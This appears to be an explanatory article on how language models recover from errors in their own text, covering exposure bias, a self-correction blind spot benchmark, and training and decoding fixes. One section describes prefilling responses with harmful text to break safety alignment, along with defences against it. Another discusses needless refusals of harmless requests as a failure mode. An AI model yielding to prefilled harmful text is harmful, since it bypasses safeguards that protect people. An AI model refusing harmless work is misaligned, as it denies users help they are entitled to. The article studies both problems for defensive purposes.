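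Some models can also carry out very long calculations in one response. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once in a second version of the running-sum task, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. That corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps if the rate is constant. As in the 100-step example, we can't tell from this success rate whether an error would have raised the rate of later ones. But GPT-5's initial rate is so low that even if an error raised it fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05%, a wrong first step would be followed by an average of only about 0.05 further errors in the next 99 steps, compared with nearly 5 in the earlier example.

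## Recovery from a bad opening

A response that opens badly can still end well if the model changes course. Years before chatbots became popular, researchers debating exposure bias disagreed about how well language models can do this.

### Does distortion build up?

A language model is trained to predict each next token of text that people wrote, but when it generates a response, it continues its own text, which may contain things that people would rarely write. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The fear is that one odd word makes the text less like what the model was trained on, which makes another odd word more likely, so that the text gets steadily worse.

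He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this by switching the text that the model had to continue. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a longer prefix. The prefix was either the article's real text or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the researchers compared their quality in the two cases:

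ratio = score after human text / score after the model's own text

A ratio of 1 means that the model writes no worse after its own text than after human text. On BLEU, a standard score that counts the word sequences a text shares with real texts, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. On four other automatic measures, it was at most 1.008. Human raters scored continuations of human text about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the prefix. Neither gap clearly grew with longer prefixes, although exposure bias should have made both grow.

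The model also recovered from deliberate damage. Shuffling all the words of a human-written prefix lowered the quality of the next 20 words by roughly 6% to 10%. The drop was smaller when the model first wrote some text of its own after the shuffled words, and it shrank further as that text got longer. After a scrambled passage about an air vice marshal, for instance, the model went back to writing fairly normal sentences about who replaced him.

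He and colleagues also describe an imaginary model that would suffer badly from exposure bias. In a language with only two words, A and B, real texts start with each word half the time. The model starts with A 90% of the time. It continues perfectly after B, but after A its probabilities are off by 0.4 in total variation distance. Its average error is therefore 0.2 after human openings and 0.36 after its own, a ratio of 1.8. They consider such a model unlikely, because training should make a model best at continuing the openings it produces most often.

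That argument is weaker for rare openings. A model that hardly ever starts with an unprompted apology may have had little training in continuing one, and any resulting harm would barely change an average over all openings.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion by adding up errors over longer texts. They borrowed a result from imitation learning, the study of how a system can learn a task by copying an expert. If a model's average error is ε per token when it reads the expert's text, its total error R over T tokens of its own text lies between two limits:

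T × ε ≤ R ≤ T² × ε

At the lower limit, an error doesn't affect later ones. The upper limit is the worst case, in which the error per token keeps growing as the text gets longer. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limits are 1 and 100.

The expert was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with extra training on Wikipedia. They tested the smallest ordinary GPT-2 on 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, letting the text run up to 512 tokens. At each position they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token were from the expert's. The total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. The table shows how far this error exceeded the lower limit and what share of four-token sequences were repetitions.

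| Decoding | Error above the lower limit | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

Under greedy decoding, one continuation kept repeating a sentence about a broken blockade. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model from following its most probable tokens into a loop like this. If so, the randomness that produces an unlucky opening can also help the model recover later.

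Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. He and colleagues scored short stretches of text and mostly used sampling, whereas the largest errors in the later study came from decoding methods without random draws and built up over hundreds of tokens. This doesn't explain all of it, because the later study still found 39% excess error with ordinary sampling. He and colleagues had also run a similar test, in which a larger model stood in for real text, and found that the smaller model's own prefixes raised its error by less than 3%.

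The choice of expert may account for some of the rest. In the 2019 test, the smaller model was trained entirely on text that the larger one generated. The GPT-2 model had no special training on Wikipedia, so its text could drift into styles that were unusual for its expert. Some of the measured error might reflect the expert's inaccuracy on unfamiliar text.

The two papers' results are also closer to each other than their conclusions suggest. An excess of 61% shows that errors do accumulate, but the upper limit for texts of this length is several hundred times the lower one. Errors didn't grow out of control in either paper. Both teams used small models without chat training, though. A model can also return to fluent English after a scrambled paragraph and still argue for a wrong answer, and neither team checked whether the continuations were true or useful.

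### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct substantive errors. A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or despite having that knowledge. To separate these cases, Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. A model will typically object when a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, but when its own response begins with that claim, it may end the response without correcting it.

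The blind spot is the share of its accuracy that the model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, as when a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in one case and 28.4% in the other. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school math problems and 448 harder math solutions in which another model had made a real mistake. On tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction, the blind spot was 62.8%. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both now old.

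Tsui measured the 64.5% rate on errors he had written into the models' responses, so models may not miss the same share of the correctable errors they make in ordinary use. In a separate test, he collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case rereading would not have helped. The blind spot shows that models can fail to use what they know, but a lack of knowledge could still explain most of the errors that go uncorrected in practice.

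Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The next table gives the average share of correct final answers after an error in the model's own text. The last column is for the corresponding reasoning model or, for Qwen3, the same model with reasoning switched on.

| Model | No addition | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
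|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Every response in this benchmark contains an error, so a word like "Wait" that prompts the model to reconsider can only help. In ordinary use, most responses may be right, and "Wait" could lead the model to abandon some of the correct ones. Its net value would depend on how often the model is wrong, as would the value of an apology for a disputed answer.

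Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples chat models learn from. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight collections of training responses. In the ordinary collections, the typical response contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained mostly on polished responses has few examples of someone noticing a mistake halfway through.

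The model's internal activations also depend on whose turn contains the error. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tsui measured the average difference, then shifted the activations at the end of the model's own error toward those for a user's error. With moderate shifts, both models generally corrected themselves more often, while shifts of the same size in random directions mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in another way. Perhaps models have learned from ordinary text that "Wait" often comes before a correction.

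### Errors in the middle of the reasoning

In the experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the main model still reached the right answer in an average of 72.2% of cases after an error in one reasoning step. This result is more hopeful than the blind spot, which suggests that models rarely correct themselves. The rate varied widely between tasks, and the table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

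| Model | School math | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Errors caused more wrong answers on tasks that were hard for the two ordinary chat models, and the type of error mattered much less. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of school math continuations and nearly two-thirds of difficult arithmetic ones. Misleading statements did so in 6.5% of school math continuations. The distilled DeepSeek model recovered more often than the other two on exam questions and hard reasoning tasks, but slightly less often than Gemma on school math. Its figures come from a much smaller and more selective sample.

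An early error was also worse than a late one. Gemma answered wrongly 33.5% of the time when the altered step came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three-quarters. An early error leaves more steps that can build on it. If this pattern extends back to the start of the chain, a wrong opening step would lead to wrong answers somewhat more often than the overall average.

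How the model recovers is harder to determine. The paper distinguishes self-correction, in which the model points out the mistake, from bypass, in which it continues as if there were no mistake. Among the responses that recovered, the share that the judge model labeled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on which answers were wrong in all 500 responses they read, and they often chose bypass where the main judge had chosen self-correction. Models may therefore recover mostly without mentioning the mistake, so counting phrases like "I made a mistake" would miss many recoveries.

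On school math, Tsui measured a blind spot of 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the same model overcame 88% of the altered steps in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The tests pose different problems, which may explain the gap. That paper used only questions that the model had already solved, changed one step and cut off everything after it, so the model still had work to do and could return to its usual solution. Tsui selected errors that carry through to a wrong answer, and if a response already looks finished, the most natural continuation is to end it. Recovery probably depends a great deal on whether the bad text leaves the question open. By that reasoning, an opening "I'm sorry" leaves more room to recover than an opening "No".

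### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a formal explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or dies away as the model writes. If hₜ is the state at token t, the effect of a disturbance over T tokens is a product of derivatives:

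F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T, where Jₜ = ∂hₜ / ∂hₜ₋₁

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, describes what happens when F acts repeatedly. With ρ = 0.8, ten applications shrink a disturbance to about 11% of its size. With ρ = 1.3, they enlarge it almost fourteenfold. The theory claims that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its relative effect on the state, κ, exceeds a threshold:

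κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory's central assumption is that the state at each token equals the state at the previous token plus an update. Standard language models don't work like this, because their internal state builds up from layer to layer at each token, and information reaches later tokens through attention and through the words themselves. The theory also makes two milder assumptions, which don't resolve this mismatch: a single step can enlarge a disturbance only by a limited factor, and one direction of growth dominates.

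When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so every word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call it vacuous in that range, which is exactly where the blind spot occurs under their theory. To explain why "Wait" works, they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which, under their theory, there is no blind spot to remove. They report measurements that fit their predictions closely, but the main theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size. The idea that errors grow in some models and fade in others may be useful, but this version of it doesn't explain why a model treats its own error differently from a user's.

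### Training models to recover

If models fail to correct themselves because they have seen few corrections, examples of corrections should help. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* by training small models from scratch on artificial math problems. Some of the solutions contained a wrong step, followed immediately by a signal to go back and then the right step. Even without extra prompting, models trained on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

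The timing of such training seems to matter. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, but the model didn't learn to correct itself in the same way. Tsui got much better results with LoRA. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections shrank its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the improvement carried over to math problems. Llama probably did better because the ordinary text it was first trained on already contained many corrections, so it only had to learn when to make them, whereas the earlier training of the models that used artificial problems had included none.

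A model with a small blind spot can still often fail to recover. After Tsui's training, Llama reached the right answer from an error in its own text on 62% of the trivial questions, 36% of the school math problems and 23% of the harder ones. A distilled DeepSeek model of the same size had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the harder problems, but it still got more than half of them wrong. It did equally badly when the error was the user's. Training of this kind can teach a model to use what it knows to correct errors in its own text, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

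Qi and colleagues applied the same idea to shallow safety alignment. They trained models on responses that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output more than half of the time without this training and less than 5% of the time with it. General helpfulness fell slightly, by about two percentage points on a test that compares a model's responses with another model's.

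The theory of critical windows predicts the drop in harmful output, but the training only teaches the model to recover by switching from compliance to refusal. To teach the reverse, the examples would have to begin with a needless refusal of a harmless request, such as one for a packing list, and then provide what the user asked for.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) produces late refusals without retraining the model. It inserts, partway through a response, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Chat models have learned to either refuse or comply just after these tokens, so inserting them again gives the model another chance to refuse. The paper reports refusal rates close to 100% even after thousands of tokens of forced harmful text, with little extra computation and few refusals of harmless requests. This is consistent with Tsui's finding that models correct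 text more readily when it belongs to another turn. When he shifted Llama's activations very strongly, the model sometimes generated the marker for a new assistant turn by itself before correcting the error.

### Testing an opening and discarding it

The methods above help a model continue after a bad opening. It is also possible to check the opening and remove it before it can affect anything. Howard and colleagues do this in refusal-gated decoding, which is meant to keep random sampling from breaking a refusal. For each prompt, their software follows these steps:

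1. It generates the start of a response greedily, one token at a time, as a test.
2. After each token, it compares the test with a list of known refusal openings. A lone "I" passes, because it could still become "I cannot".
3. If the test no longer matches any opening on the list, the software deletes it and samples an ordinary response from the original prompt.
4. If the match lasts until the response is complete, or until it reaches the length limit, the software returns the greedy refusal.

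Deleting the test is essential because a response that continued from it would always have a greedy opening, and users would lose the variety they wanted from a high temperature. Since the model never reads the deleted tokens again, the responses in step 3 have exactly the same distribution as they would under ordinary sampling.

At temperature 2, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. A simpler procedure, which always generates a whole greedy response first, did no better and took nearly twice as long as ordinary sampling. Refusal-gated decoding added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse, because most tests end after a few tokens and the software reuses its computations for the prompt. A variant that first checks the model's internal activations added at most 0.5%.

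The remaining losses come from refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen2.5, the test missed refusals on 20.3% of the prompts that the model refuses. In about four-fifths of these cases the model still refused in its sampled response, so the overall loss was 4.3%.

This method doesn't protect users from unlucky refusals. In the toy case, the greedy opening of the packing list is "Here", so the test ends at once and the software samples from the prompt, with the same 9% chance of an apology as before. If the model's greedy response is a needless refusal, the method makes it permanent. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it preserves every greedy refusal, whether or not the request is harmful.

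The same technique could also work in reverse. If the greedy test isn't a refusal but the sampled response starts like one, the software could delete the sampled opening and draw again. In the toy model, one extra draw would reduce the chance of an apology from 9% to 0.8% and use only a few more tokens. The model would still refuse any request that it refuses under greedy decoding. The filter would also delete some apologetic openings that would have led to good answers, but this would do little harm because the replacements would usually be good too.

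### Drawing again from the prompt

Users can do something similar themselves by regenerating a whole response. Earlier, the toy figures for apologies gave an overall failure rate of 16.3%. If each draw fails independently at that rate, the chance that three draws all fail is

0.163³ = 0.0043

or about 0.4%. Someone who stops at the first good response needs 1.19 draws on average, so the extra cost is modest. The user doesn't have to know why a response failed, and a bad opening has no effect on the next attempt.

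The 0.4% figure assumes that someone can recognize the good response. That is easy when the failure is an apology with no packing list, but much harder when it is a confident wrong answer about a prime number. A user who picks one of three responses at random still gets a failure 16.3% of the time.

An imperfect check falls in between. Suppose that a user accepts every good response but also accepts one bad response in five. The user redraws after each rejection, up to three draws in all, and keeps the third whatever it is like. The chance of ending up with a bad response is

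0.0326 × (1 + 0.1304 + 0.1304²) + 0.1304³ = 0.040

where 0.0326 is the chance of drawing a bad response and accepting it, and 0.1304 is the chance of drawing one and rejecting it. The result is 4.0%, about nine times the rate with a perfect check. Once a few draws are available, most of the remaining failures come from the check.

Fresh draws also can't fix a failure caused by the prompt. A failure rate of 16.3% over many prompts could mean that 10% of them always fail and the other 90% fail 7% of the time. Three draws would then all fail for 10.03% of prompts, nearly all of them prompts that always fail, compared with 0.4% if every prompt had the same failure rate. So when the first two responses fail in the same way, the prompt is a more likely cause than bad luck. In this example, a prompt that has failed twice has a 96% chance of being one that always fails.

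GPT-4's wrong first answers to the flight and prime questions were failures of this kind, since sampling hardly changed the error rate. Forcing a different first token, as in the branching experiments, can produce responses that ordinary sampling almost never does. Otherwise the user has to change the prompt.

To resample a reasoning model's response, the software must regenerate the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. If it kept reasoning that ended in a plan to refuse, the new answer would most likely be another refusal.

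### A fresh start or a correction

Instead of regenerating a bad response, a user can say that something is wrong and ask the model to fix it, but the bad response then stays in the context. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites 2024 research which found that models don't reliably correct themselves when asked to review their work without outside feedback. The self-conditioning results also support starting over, since separate attempts helped GPT-OSS-20B more than repeated revision did. The case is even clearer when the text is strongly negative, because none of the models in the frustration experiments consistently recovered from it.

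Models are more likely to flag errors in text that isn't part of the response they are writing, so a new message, which ends the model's turn, has one advantage over hoping that the model will correct itself mid-response. Pasting a doubtful answer into a new conversation for the model to check goes further, because it puts the error in the user's message. Tsui suggests that systems in which several models check one another may benefit from this effect. But his models caught at most 10.8% of their own natural errors when he presented them this way, so a check that finds no error is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

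A correction is most useful when it contains new information. If the packing list has no tent because the user never mentioned camping overnight, regenerating will produce more lists without a tent. The user can solve this with one sentence in a follow-up message saying that they will camp overnight. They could also add that sentence to the original request and regenerate, which removes the flawed list from the context.

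When a long response contains a small error, such as one wrong date in a 2,000-word report, regenerating the whole response discards everything that was right and may introduce an error elsewhere. Asking for only the date to be changed gives the model an easy task, and the user can check the result at a glance.

A fresh start can also be the wrong choice once a model has acted on its mistake, as in the experiments with wrong entries in a plan. An agent that has booked the wrong venue needs a record of the booking to cancel it.
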